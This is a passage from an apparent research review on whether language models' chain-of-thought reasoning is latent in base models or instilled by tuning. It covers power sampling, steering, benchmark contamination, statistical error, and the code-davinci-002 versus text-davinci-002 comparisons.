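where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ as a rewrite of x. A likelier text usually replaces a less likely one, and the reverse happens only sometimes. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

The table gives accuracy in percent for two base models and versions of them trained with RLVR on problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. MATH500 is a sample of MATH's test problems, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

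| Base model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RLVR version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 87% of the improvement from RLVR for both models. It did better than RLVR on programming, which the RLVR versions had not been trained on. Low-temperature sampling alone recovered 67% of the MATH500 improvement for the first model and 54% for the second, so much of the apparent benefit of RLVR came from comparing it with a way of sampling that understated the base model's ability.

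The power sampling results seem to contradict Wang and Zhou's finding that the most likely text is often wrong. The length of the models' usual answers may explain the difference. PaLM-2 Large tended to give short direct answers, which can be more likely than long reasoned ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote about 600 tokens per MATH500 problem, so power sampling mostly selected from reasoned answers.

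Power sampling gave much weaker results in a tougher test. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three newer base models with RLVR, then tried power sampling on the same models without that training. Power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of RLVR's improvement on MATH-500 and brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. The share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the method may work poorly on long solutions.

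Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues sampled from the base models at a fairly low temperature. But Karan and Du's method still recovered 61% and 70% of the remaining improvement on MATH500 when measured from the low-temperature scores. Differences in the models and RLVR training probably account for some of the rest of the disagreement.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question why power sampling works. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, they found that existing methods don't come close to the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. A much simpler procedure, which writes several texts at once and repeatedly keeps the most likely, gave most of the same benefit. Fine-tuning models to match the power distribution more closely produced noisy gains, limited to certain models and tasks.

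This weakens Karan and Du's theory more than it weakens the elicitation view, since the simpler procedure also relies only on the base model's own probabilities. It does suggest a limit, which is that sharpening makes a model wrong more often when the base model's most likely answer is wrong. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that repeated answers can then form "a stable but incorrect consensus".

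### Guiding a base model with its trained counterpart

Another approach uses a trained model to guide the base model as it writes. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) collected about 430,000 sentences from "thinking models", which developers have trained to reason at length. An algorithm used the models' internal activity to sort the sentences into a small number of types, which stand for kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach.

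For each type, they then computed a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal activity, makes it more likely to write that kind of sentence. As the base model writes, the thinking model processes the same text, and its activity determines which vector to apply. The program tries the vector at several strengths and keeps whichever resulting token the thinking model assigns the highest probability.

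In the most successful case, steering raised Qwen2.5-32B from 63.4% to 84.4% on MATH500. QwQ-32B, the thinking model that guided it, scored 86.4%, so steering closed 91% of the gap, though it was applied to only 12% of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies most reasoning skills and RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use them.

The paper's control experiments make this less clear. They included a general vector fitted to whole passages of the thinking model's reasoning. With this vector alone, the base model reached 76.8%, which accounts for 13.4 of the 21.0 points gained. Adding the specific vectors at random times gave 77.8%, so correct timing added 6.6 points, less than a third of the total gain.

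On MATH500, steering also worked less well with four thinking models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, recovering between 3.5% and 58.2% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the steering vectors may have been less accurate for the smaller models, and that imitation, too, may mainly teach a model when to use its skills. But the low figures also fit the earlier evidence that training on a stronger model's solutions can add something the base model lacked.

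Zhang and colleagues measured more directly how much help a base model needs. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside its RLVR version on 120 AIME problems and used the RLVR version's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the improvement achieved by the RLVR version, which scored 19.3%.

The RLVR version usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a surprising 35% of the improvement. The later tokens were harder to imitate. The RLVR version often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when a fixed rule inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Where the word appears evidently matters a great deal, and the rule did not place it well.

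### When an ability counts as latent

The claim that an ability was "already present" before tuning means little if any successful search for a correct solution counts as evidence. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so a long enough search would find a correct solution to nearly any problem, as would a program that types at random. Every model would then have nearly every ability, and no result could count against elicitation.

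A useful definition of latent ability has to limit the methods that can be used to elicit it. An ability is latent in a model if some method gets the unchanged model to solve new problems reliably with only brief general guidance, little extra computation and no information about individual problems.

Information about individual problems matters most, because enough of it gives away the answer. Choosing one option from N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits of information. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so stating it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If a base model writes 256 solutions and someone with an answer key picks out a correct one, the choice can supply up to log₂ 256 = 8 bits, which is most of the answer. This is one reason to be careful with pass@k studies.

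General guidance is less of a concern because a prompt that stays the same for every problem can't contain the answers to new ones, though a long prompt could still teach a method. The table compares the elicitation methods on these terms. "Cost" is roughly how much text a model has to write compared with one ordinary answer.

| Method | General guidance | Help with each problem | Cost | Change in accuracy (%) |
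|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step cue | Five words | None | 1 | PaLM, GSM8K: 12.5 → 43.0 |
| Worked examples | Eight solutions | None | 1 | LaMDA, MultiArith: 7.6 → 45.0 |
| CoT-decoding | A rule for choosing answers | None | 10 | Mistral-7B, GSM8K: 9.9 → 25.1 |
| Power sampling | The value of α | None | About 9 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500: 49.6 → 74.8 |
| Opening with "Alright" | One word from the RLVR version | None | 1 | Qwen3-4B, AIME: 10.0 → 13.2 |
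| Steering | Vectors fitted to thinking models' text | A thinking model guides the choice of tokens | Two models at once | Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500: 63.4 → 84.4 |
| Borrowing tokens | None | The RLVR version chooses about 4% of tokens | Two models at once | Qwen3-4B, AIME: 10.0 → 18.4 |

Power sampling has since become faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version that takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary decoding. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports another that is 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's version and at least as accurate in 13 of 16 comparisons.

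The first four methods meet the definition reasonably well. Their results are good evidence that large base models have a latent ability to reason through school arithmetic, and that some newer ones have it for many competition problems.

The last two methods do not meet it. The RLVR version chose 4% of the tokens, or about 250 in an average answer of about 6,200, which is easily enough to carry 10 bits. Most of the changes were ordinary differences in wording, and the RLVR version probably wasn't passing on answers in any direct way. Still, the experiment can't show that the base model would have solved the problems by itself. Without such help, the best AIME result from Zhang and colleagues was the 35% that came from a single opening word, so the case for elicitation is much weaker on hard problems than on easy ones.

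The definition sets no exact limits for "brief" and "little", and any such limits would be arbitrary. Reporting the resources a method uses, and also trying it on a weaker model, is more informative. If the weaker model improves just as much, the method is probably supplying the ability. LaMDA's worked examples did not help its smaller versions, so they pass this check.

By the same standard, davinci had some latent ability at arithmetic, since it reached 44.3% on MultiArith with eight worked examples. With the same examples, text-davinci-002 reached 93.0%. Elicitation could explain the 48.7-point gap only if davinci had much more ability than the examples brought out, or if text-davinci-002 was built on a different base model that already had most of that ability.

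## The view that the comparison cannot answer the question

Ye and Durrett were the first to argue that little could be concluded from the comparison, because OpenAI had not explained how it made text-davinci-002. Without knowing what changed between the two models, researchers cannot attribute the difference in chain-of-thought ability to any one change.

Their finding that instruction tuning alone was not enough does not conflict with this, because it comes from comparing davinci with text-davinci-001. OpenAI later named text-davinci-002's base model but not its training data, so most of the original objection still applies.

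A sceptic can also question the measurements. If the gain from chain-of-thought prompting is a poor measure of chain-of-thought ability, or if the newer model was trained on the test questions or similar ones, the two models may differ much less in that ability than the 2022 results suggest.

### Unequal starting points

A model that already answers most questions correctly has less room to improve. On ADVHOTPOT, text-davinci-002 could have gained at most 22.3 points, while davinci could have gained 50.9. One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the errors the model made with the direct prompt:

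share of errors removed = CoT gain / (100 − direct accuracy)

| Model | Accuracy on ADVHOTPOT (%) | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 49.7 → 52.6 | 2.9 | 5.8% |
| davinci | 49.1 → 54.1 | 5.0 | 9.8% |
| text-davinci-001 | 53.2 → 58.2 | 5.0 | 10.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 77.7 → 82.4 | 4.7 | 21.1% |

In percentage points, text-davinci-002 gains the third most from CoT, but it ranks first by a wide margin in the share of errors removed. A third measure, the ratio of accuracy with CoT to accuracy without it, can favor the weakest model. On MultiArith, few-shot CoT multiplied davinci's accuracy by 5.5 and text-davinci-002's by only 2.8.

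None of these measures is right for every purpose, but on SYNTH and MultiArith, text-davinci-002 gained more than text-davinci-001 both in percentage points and in the share of errors removed. Chain-of-thought prompting removed 53% of text-davinci-002's errors on SYNTH and 89% on few-shot MultiArith, compared with 8% and 27% for text-davinci-001. The choice between these two measures matters only where the models' gains were close.

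### Questions chosen with one model in mind

Ye and Durrett designed their ADVHOTPOT test based on how text-davinci-001 performed. They used the adversarial version of the dataset because the model did well on the ordinary one. They then ran the model on 1,000 questions and drew 125 that it had answered correctly and 125 that it had not.

Balancing the set affects the size of the gain for every model. Suppose text-davinci-001 had answered 70% of the 1,000 questions correctly, and explanations help text-davinci-002 only on the questions text-davinci-001 missed. Those questions make up half of the balanced set, so a gain of 4.7 points on that set would mean a gain of 9.4 points on them. They would make up only 30% of the original mix, so the overall gain there would be 2.8 points.

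Selection can also create a false gain for the model used to select. Some of text-davinci-001's wrong answers were probably near misses, which any new prompt might turn into right ones. That does not seem to have happened here, since the model scored slightly lower when it explained its answers afterwards than it did with the direct prompt.

The problem also affects only one dataset. A program generated the SYNTH puzzles from templates and random names, and MultiArith is an older set of 600 problems that was not filtered using these models' answers.

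### Small test sets

A score on 250 questions is only an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of that kind. For n questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 250 questions, the standard error is 3.2 points at 50% accuracy and 2.1 points at 86.9%, text-davinci-002's best score on SYNTH. The spread that Ye and Durrett report, from 0.5 to 7.8 points, measures a separate source of error, the choice of examples in the prompt. They tested every set of examples on the same 250 questions, so averaging over several sets reduces the error from the examples but does little to reduce the error from the choice of questions.

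The dispute is over the gap between two models' CoT gains. That gap is calculated from four scores, each with its own error, and the table combines the four errors by adding their squares.

| Test | Questions | Gap between the 001 and 002 gains | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, few-shot | 250 | +11.2 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| ADVHOTPOT, few-shot | 250 | −0.3 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
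| E-SNLI, few-shot | 250 | +21.5 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| MultiArith, few-shot | 600 | +36.5 | 3.3 | 11.2 |
| MultiArith, zero-shot | 600 | +21.2 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

This calculation treats the four scores as independent, which probably overstates the error because both models answered the same questions. By this estimate, the SYNTH gap falls short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors, and the E-SNLI gap passes it mainly because explanations lowered text-davinci-001's score.

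Ye and Durrett used 250 questions to save money, since testing one model on all three datasets cost about $1,200, and they judged that sample large enough to tell the prompting methods apart. That judgment is fair for text-davinci-002's own gain on SYNTH, which is about 3.5 standard errors, but comparing gains between models requires more data.

The MultiArith gaps are much too large to be sampling error. The few-shot row does not account for variation between example sets, because Kojima and colleagues used only one set. Even if each of the four scores had varied by 7.8 points, the largest spread in the other study, the gap would still be 2.3 standard errors.

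The tests also disagree with one another, and task type explains this better than noise does. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 100 papers, ran 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and logic. It is therefore not surprising to see a large difference on MultiArith and none on ADVHOTPOT.

### Prompt wording and the reading of answers

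The order of two statements in the explanation had a large effect on Ye and Durrett's most striking result. Their usual SYNTH explanation has the form "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle". In an appendix, they put the statement about Mary first. The table gives percent accuracy, with the CoT gain in brackets.

| Model | Direct | Usual order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
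| davinci | 49.5 | 47.1 (−2.4) | 48.0 (−1.5) |
| text-davinci-001 | 54.8 | 58.5 (+3.7) | 50.6 (−4.2) |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 | 86.9 (+14.9) | 75.3 (+3.3) |

Reversing the sentences removed more than three-quarters of text-davinci-002's gain, probably because the explanation then has to start with Mary's name, which is the answer. The model must choose before it has written down who the student is, so the rest of the explanation can't help it choose. text-davinci-002's reversed explanations always supported its answer, but about a fifth of them misstated the puzzle.

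This result shows that a gain measured with one prompt may not hold for another that looks equivalent. It also suggests that the order of the written steps affected text-davinci-002's performance, as one would expect if it was using them. The gap between its gain and text-davinci-001's was still 7.5 points, down from 11.2.

Marking programs can underestimate base models in particular. A common kind takes the last number in a response, so if a base model correctly answers 81 and then makes up another question about 12 apples, the program may record 12. Kojima and colleagues avoided this by cutting the output at the next question. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people extract badly formatted answers for some models, and their findings changed little.

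Chat formatting is a greater risk with newer models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with and without the official chat format. The format sharply lowered both models' scores, presumably because they had never trained on it. When the chat format lowers a base model's starting score in this way, much of the improvement from later training may only be adaptation to the format.

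These problems weaken comparisons between davinci and the tuned models. They matter less when comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002, since OpenAI tuned both and researchers scored their answers the same way.

### Models that reason without being asked

A CoT gain is the difference between a model's results with two prompts, and it means little if the model writes out its reasoning with both. In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT did this on arithmetic problems. One problem describes a tower of 32 blocks, with 4 blue, twice as many yellow and an unknown number of red. Given only the question, ChatGPT set up an equation and found that 20 blocks were red, while GPT-3 and Codex wrote no steps.

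The researchers tried three prompts: the question alone, the question with an answer phrase like those Kojima and colleagues used, and the question with the step-by-step cue. The table gives ChatGPT's percent accuracy with each. In the shuffled objects task, the model has to work out who holds what after a series of swaps.

| Test | Question alone | Answer phrase | Step-by-step cue | Gain over question alone | Gain over answer phrase |
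|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 91.8 | 79.0 | 96.0 | +4.2 | +17.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.8 | 44.0 | 74.4 | −1.4 | +30.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.2 | 74.0 | 68.3 | −4.9 | −5.7 |
| Shuffled objects | 27.7 | 30.7 | 58.9 | +31.2 | +28.2 |

Chain-of-thought prompting either lowers ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K by 1.4 points or raises it by 30.4, depending on the baseline. text-davinci-002 gained 30.3 points over the answer phrase on the same test, but its accuracy with the cue was only 40.7%. Two models can therefore have nearly the same gain and very different abilities.

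ChatGPT's GSM8K score fell by 31.8 points when prompted for an immediate answer, so the model still depended heavily on written steps. Chen and colleagues concluded that CoT prompting "is no longer effective" for ChatGPT on arithmetic, but it would be more accurate to call the CoT cue unnecessary.

They suspected that ChatGPT had trained on arithmetic datasets with written reasoning and had in effect memorised the instruction to reason. Their evidence was that OpenAI had used GSM8K's training problems for GPT-4. ChatGPT may have been trained on those problems too, but any large collection of worked solutions could have produced the habit of reasoning without being told to.

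Later models show the pattern more strongly. A personal blog post, *chain-of-thought in large language models*, reports an informal test in which GPT-4.1 scored 94.8% on GSM8K with ordinary prompting and 94.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. The score fell to 48.8% when the model had to answer before reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting thus added almost nothing in this test, even though reasoning first raised the score by about 46 points. Worked examples may also be becoming less useful. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that zero-shot prompts can beat few-shot ones in mathematical reasoning.

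The best way to address spontaneous reasoning is to use a baseline that discourages it. Kojima and colleagues did this with their answer phrases in 2022, so spontaneous reasoning probably did not distort their zero-shot comparison much. It is a more serious problem when extending the comparison to current models.

### Curves that join two generations

The best-known plots of performance against model size for OpenAI's models combine small models from the 001 series with text-davinci-002. This exaggerates the effect of size on both the CoT gain and accuracy.

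On few-shot MultiArith, the gain rises by 60.3 points from text-curie-001 to text-davinci-002. Only 23.8 of those points come from the step up in size between text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001. The other 36.5 appear between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which such charts place at the same size. That placement is a guess, because OpenAI never disclosed how many parameters text-davinci-002 had.

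Imprecise model names obscure the problem. Chen and colleagues attribute a zero-shot gain on MultiArith to "GPT-3", but the gain was text-davinci-002's and was about four times as large as the original GPT-3's. The survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) correctly attributes it to text-davinci-002.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on what the models were trained on. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that the models it tested stayed near chance on MMLU until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. After further training on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, models began to beat chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as many. This lowered the threshold from 6.9 billion parameters to 410 million.

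### Practice on the kind of task being tested

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this kind of practice "training on the test task". For example, a developer might add exam-style questions to the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. This differs from training on the test questions themselves, which researchers agree is wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such choices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but the choices make models hard to compare.

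To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models, some from before November 2023 and some from after it. They fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

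Their correction is to fine-tune every model on the same practice questions before the test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage disappeared.

A control experiment supports this interpretation. Copies of the older models that were fine-tuned on the same data gained an advantage over the originals similar to that of the newer models. The advantage disappeared when both the copies and the originals were trained further.

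They also found evidence that the newer models had not simply memorised answers. On two tests of science and common sense, ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models did about equally well when researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers. When the same questions appeared as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models did clearly better, probably just because they were better at multiple choice.

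Some differences remain after the correction. Models with more pretraining computation still score higher. On two harder tests, extra practice reduced the newer models' lead by only 19% (MMLU Pro) and 33% (the most difficult problems in MATH), and the remaining lead was still statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice data suited these tests poorly. For example, MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

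The GSM8K result is also less precise than "disappeared" suggests. In one version of the analysis, the remaining difference was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about six points in either direction.

A deeper problem with the correction is that solving 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model to reason as well as prepare it for a test. If code-davinci-002 learned to reason from worked solutions in its training data, giving davinci the same solutions might close the gap. That would show where the ability came from, but the ability would still be real. The correction is most useful for finding out whether one base model has more potential than another, and it cannot determine whether a model could reason before the extra practice.

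### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, in the narrow sense, means that the training data included test questions or close copies of them. A direct way to check is to write a new test that matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K by hiring people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

The new problems were designed to match GSM8K's difficulty. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones.

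Some models, including most of the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The strongest models showed little or no drop. Even models with large drops could reason to some extent. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

Contamination seems to explain only part of these drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop gave the questions a fairly low probability. Its training used a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps, and Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about correct solutions. By contrast, the Llemma models' scores hardly fell, even though their public training data contain a few GSM8K problems.

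The evidence of contamination is much stronger for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues gave models only the first part of a question and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. When one prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the exact missing words, about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. The next table shows the results when models saw the first 60% of each question.

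| Model | Test | Rest of question reproduced exactly (%) | Correct answer given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

LiveMathBench's questions appeared after Qwen2.5, so the model could not have seen them in training. Its failure to complete them makes it very unlikely that the model was just good at guessing how mathematics questions end. It also reproduced 20% of the AIME 2024 questions exactly but none from AIME 2025.

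This weakens some of the evidence that base models can already reason. With power sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have improved on MATH500 partly by recalling solutions. Recall cannot be the whole explanation, since power sampling also helped on programming and science questions, though those tests may also be contaminated.

To avoid the problem, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with random numbers. They used it to check the claim that random rewards can improve a model's reasoning. Qwen2.5's accuracy on these expressions fell steadily with the number of steps, as expected of a model that has to calculate. However, such expressions test only a small part of mathematical reasoning.

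*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check for overlap between 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME. The check searched for identical passages and near-duplicates and also compared meaning, so it can catch paraphrased questions that a search for identical text would miss. But it covers only the new training tasks, and the base model may have seen the test questions during pretraining.

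*BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that a test can also influence results without entering the training data, when researchers use it repeatedly to make choices. As a small example, Kojima and colleagues chose the step-by-step cue based on text-davinci-002's MultiArith scores.

### Whether exposure could explain text-davinci-002's lead

No one checked text-davinci-002 for contamination with these methods while it was available. The dates and the results still rule out some possibilities.

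MultiArith was public by 2016, before the training cutoffs of davinci and code-davinci-002, so both could have been trained on it. If text-davinci-002 had memorised the answers, it should have done well when asked for them directly, but it scored only 17.7% without examples and 33.7% with them. It is harder to rule out that it memorised whole solutions and needed to write them out to reach the answers.

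GSM8K is a better test in this respect. OpenAI released it in late 2021, after code-davinci-002's training data cutoff in June of that year, and text-davinci-002 still gained 31.3 points on it. But OpenAI created the dataset, so it could have used the problems before releasing them or added them during tuning.

SYNTH and the logic problems from Saparov and He are safer still, because the researchers generated the questions themselves. Memorised answers cannot explain text-davinci-002's lead on them, though training on similar tasks could. Ye and Durrett modelled SYNTH on a task from bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles public since about 2015. They found that RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, needed only about 500 training examples to solve SYNTH almost perfectly. A few hundred similar puzzles in OpenAI's undisclosed data might therefore have been enough to raise text-davinci-002's score.

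## What tuning changes when the base model is held fixed

If instruction tuning gives a model its chain-of-thought ability, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting should grow when a developer tunes a base model and changes nothing else. If tuning only makes an existing ability easier to elicit, the base model should already show most of that gain when prompted with good worked examples. Comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 can't separate these possibilities, but comparing text-davinci-002 with its base model, code-davinci-002, comes much closer.

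### A two-by-two comparison

The ideal experiment would compare an old and a new base model, each with and without the same tuning. OpenAI's models roughly fit this design. Each cell below gives few-shot accuracy on MultiArith with direct prompting, then with chain-of-thought prompting, and the gain in brackets.

| | Untuned | Tuned with FeedME |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | davinci: 8.1 → 44.3 (+36.2) | text-davinci-001: 14.0 → 36.8 (+22.8) |
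| New base | code-davinci-002: 44.0 → 96.2 (+52.2) | text-davinci-002: 33.8 → 91.7 (+57.9) |

The top row comes from Kojima and colleagues and the bottom row from the appendix of Wei and colleagues' paper. Both groups used the same eight worked examples, and their scores for text-davinci-002 differ by at most 1.3 points, so it seems safe to combine their results.

The effect of tuning is the difference between the two gains in a row:

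- Old base: 22.8 − 36.2 = −13.4 points
- New base: 57.9 − 52.2 = +5.7 points

In this table, text-davinci-002's gain is 35.1 points larger than text-davinci-001's. The difference between the two untuned models accounts for 16.0 of those points. The other 19.1 arise because tuning lowered the gain on the old base and raised it on the new one. On the new base, tuning lowered accuracy with both prompts, and the gain rose only because direct accuracy fell by 10.2 points while accuracy with reasoning fell by 4.5.

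The effect of tuning is clearer in accuracy with written reasoning, which rises by 54.9 points from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 and by 51.9 points between their untuned base models. Tuning lowered this accuracy on both base models. Given the same worked examples, code-davinci-002 could already do what set text-davinci-002 apart from text-davinci-001 on this test.

The table only approximates the ideal experiment. OpenAI called code-davinci-002 a base model, and *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts* (Zhang, Dugan and colleagues, 2023) states that it had no supervised instruction tuning, but Fu, Peng and Khot thought it very likely had some. If they were right, the bottom row compares a model with some tuning to one with more, and misses any effect of the earlier tuning. OpenAI may also have used different FeedME data for the two tuned models, in which case the rows differ in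 more than the base model.

These results are also all few-shot. On the old base model, tuning raised the zero-shot gain by 24.1 points, but the table doesn't show whether it did the same on the new one.

### The same examples before and after tuning

Code-davinci-002 scores 96.2% on MultiArith, which leaves little room for improvement, so this test can't show much about the effect of tuning. Wei and colleagues also tested both models on harder problems. AQuA is multiple-choice algebra, and MAWPS combines four sets of word problems, including MultiArith. In the other three tests, the model works out dates, judges whether statements about sports are plausible, and plans a robot's actions (SayCan).

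| Test | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | Change in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 → 63.1 (+43.4) | 15.6 → 46.9 (+31.3) | −12.1 |
| SVAMP | 69.9 → 76.4 (+6.5) | 65.7 → 68.9 (+3.2) | −3.3 |
| ASDiv | 74.0 → 80.4 (+6.4) | 70.3 → 71.3 (+1.0) | −5.4 |
| AQuA | 29.5 → 45.3 (+15.8) | 24.8 → 35.8 (+11.0) | −4.8 |
| MAWPS | 78.7 → 92.6 (+13.9) | 72.7 → 87.1 (+14.4) | +0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.3 → 77.9 (−4.4) | 79.5 → 73.5 (−6.0) | −1.6 |
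| StrategyQA | 67.1 → 73.2 (+6.1) | 65.9 → 65.4 (−0.5) | −6.6 |
| Dates | 49.0 → 64.8 (+15.8) | 43.8 → 52.1 (+8.3) | −7.5 |
| Sports | 71.7 → 98.5 (+26.8) | 69.6 → 82.4 (+12.8) | −14.0 |
| SayCan | 85.8 → 88.3 (+2.5) | 81.7 → 87.5 (+5.8) | +3.3 |

The base model scored higher than the tuned model on all ten tests, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. On average, the tuned model's accuracy was 3.8 points lower with direct prompting and 9.0 points lower with chain-of-thought prompting, so its gain from chain of thought was about 5 points smaller. The tuned model had the larger gain on only two tests. One of those differences is tiny, and the other, on SayCan, amounts to four questions out of 120.

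This is the opposite of what one would expect if FeedME had supplied the ability. An unlucky prompt also doesn't easily explain the largest differences. On GSM8K, Wei and colleagues varied the worked examples only for LaMDA, whose accuracy ranged from 11.1% to 17.6%. The 16.2-point gap between the two OpenAI models on the same test is much wider than that 6.5-point range, though some of their gaps on other tests are not.

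The tuned model, text-davinci-002, must have made most of its additional mistakes in deciding what to calculate, not in the arithmetic. Wei and colleagues also had a Python program recalculate the equations in the models' answers, which raised code-davinci-002 to 65.4% on GSM8K and text-davinci-002 to 49.6%, but still left a gap of 15.8 points.

The same GSM8K scores have led to a mistaken argument for training on code. In their survey *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting*, Qiao, Ou and colleagues (2022) observe that Codex does much better than GPT-3 at the same size and suggest that its code training is responsible. Their chart uses Wei and colleagues' results, in which "GPT-3" is text-davinci-002. OpenAI built that model on code-davinci-002, so both models had the code training, and the gap between them is evidence about tuning.

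### Results on BIG-Bench Hard

The harder tasks of BIG-Bench Hard show a similar loss. Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, collected few-shot results for OpenAI's models from earlier papers. These are their percent accuracies with a chain of thought:

| Model | Tuning after code-davinci-002 | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | None | 66.6 | 64.5 | 73.7 |
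| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 55.4 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning with PPO | Not listed | 64.6 | 70.7 |

BIG-Bench Hard has about 6,500 problems, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.8 points. The 6.5-point drop from code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002 is far too large to be sampling error. text-davinci-003 recovered about half of the loss on BIG-Bench Hard and all of it on MMLU, but it did not clearly outperform the base model on either.

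Fu, Ou and colleagues took a more favorable view of RLHF. Five of the top six models in their ranking were trained with it, which they considered a strong sign that it works. But those models came from several companies and had different base models. Among OpenAI's models, the base model scored highest on BIG-Bench Hard, ahead of text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo (70.1%).

Tuning can also raise these scores. Google's Flan-PaLM, whose tuning data included written reasoning, scored 66.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 62.0% for PaLM.

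Measuring the gain from chain of thought also requires the models' scores with direct prompts. Suzgun and others, who created BIG-Bench Hard in 2022, tested Codex and InstructGPT (presumably code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002) with both direct and chain-of-thought prompts. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues replotted these results in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) and found that Codex gained more from chain of thought than InstructGPT did. Its high average came mainly from algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating "not ( ( not not True ) )". On tasks that require understanding ordinary language, its improvement was small or negative.

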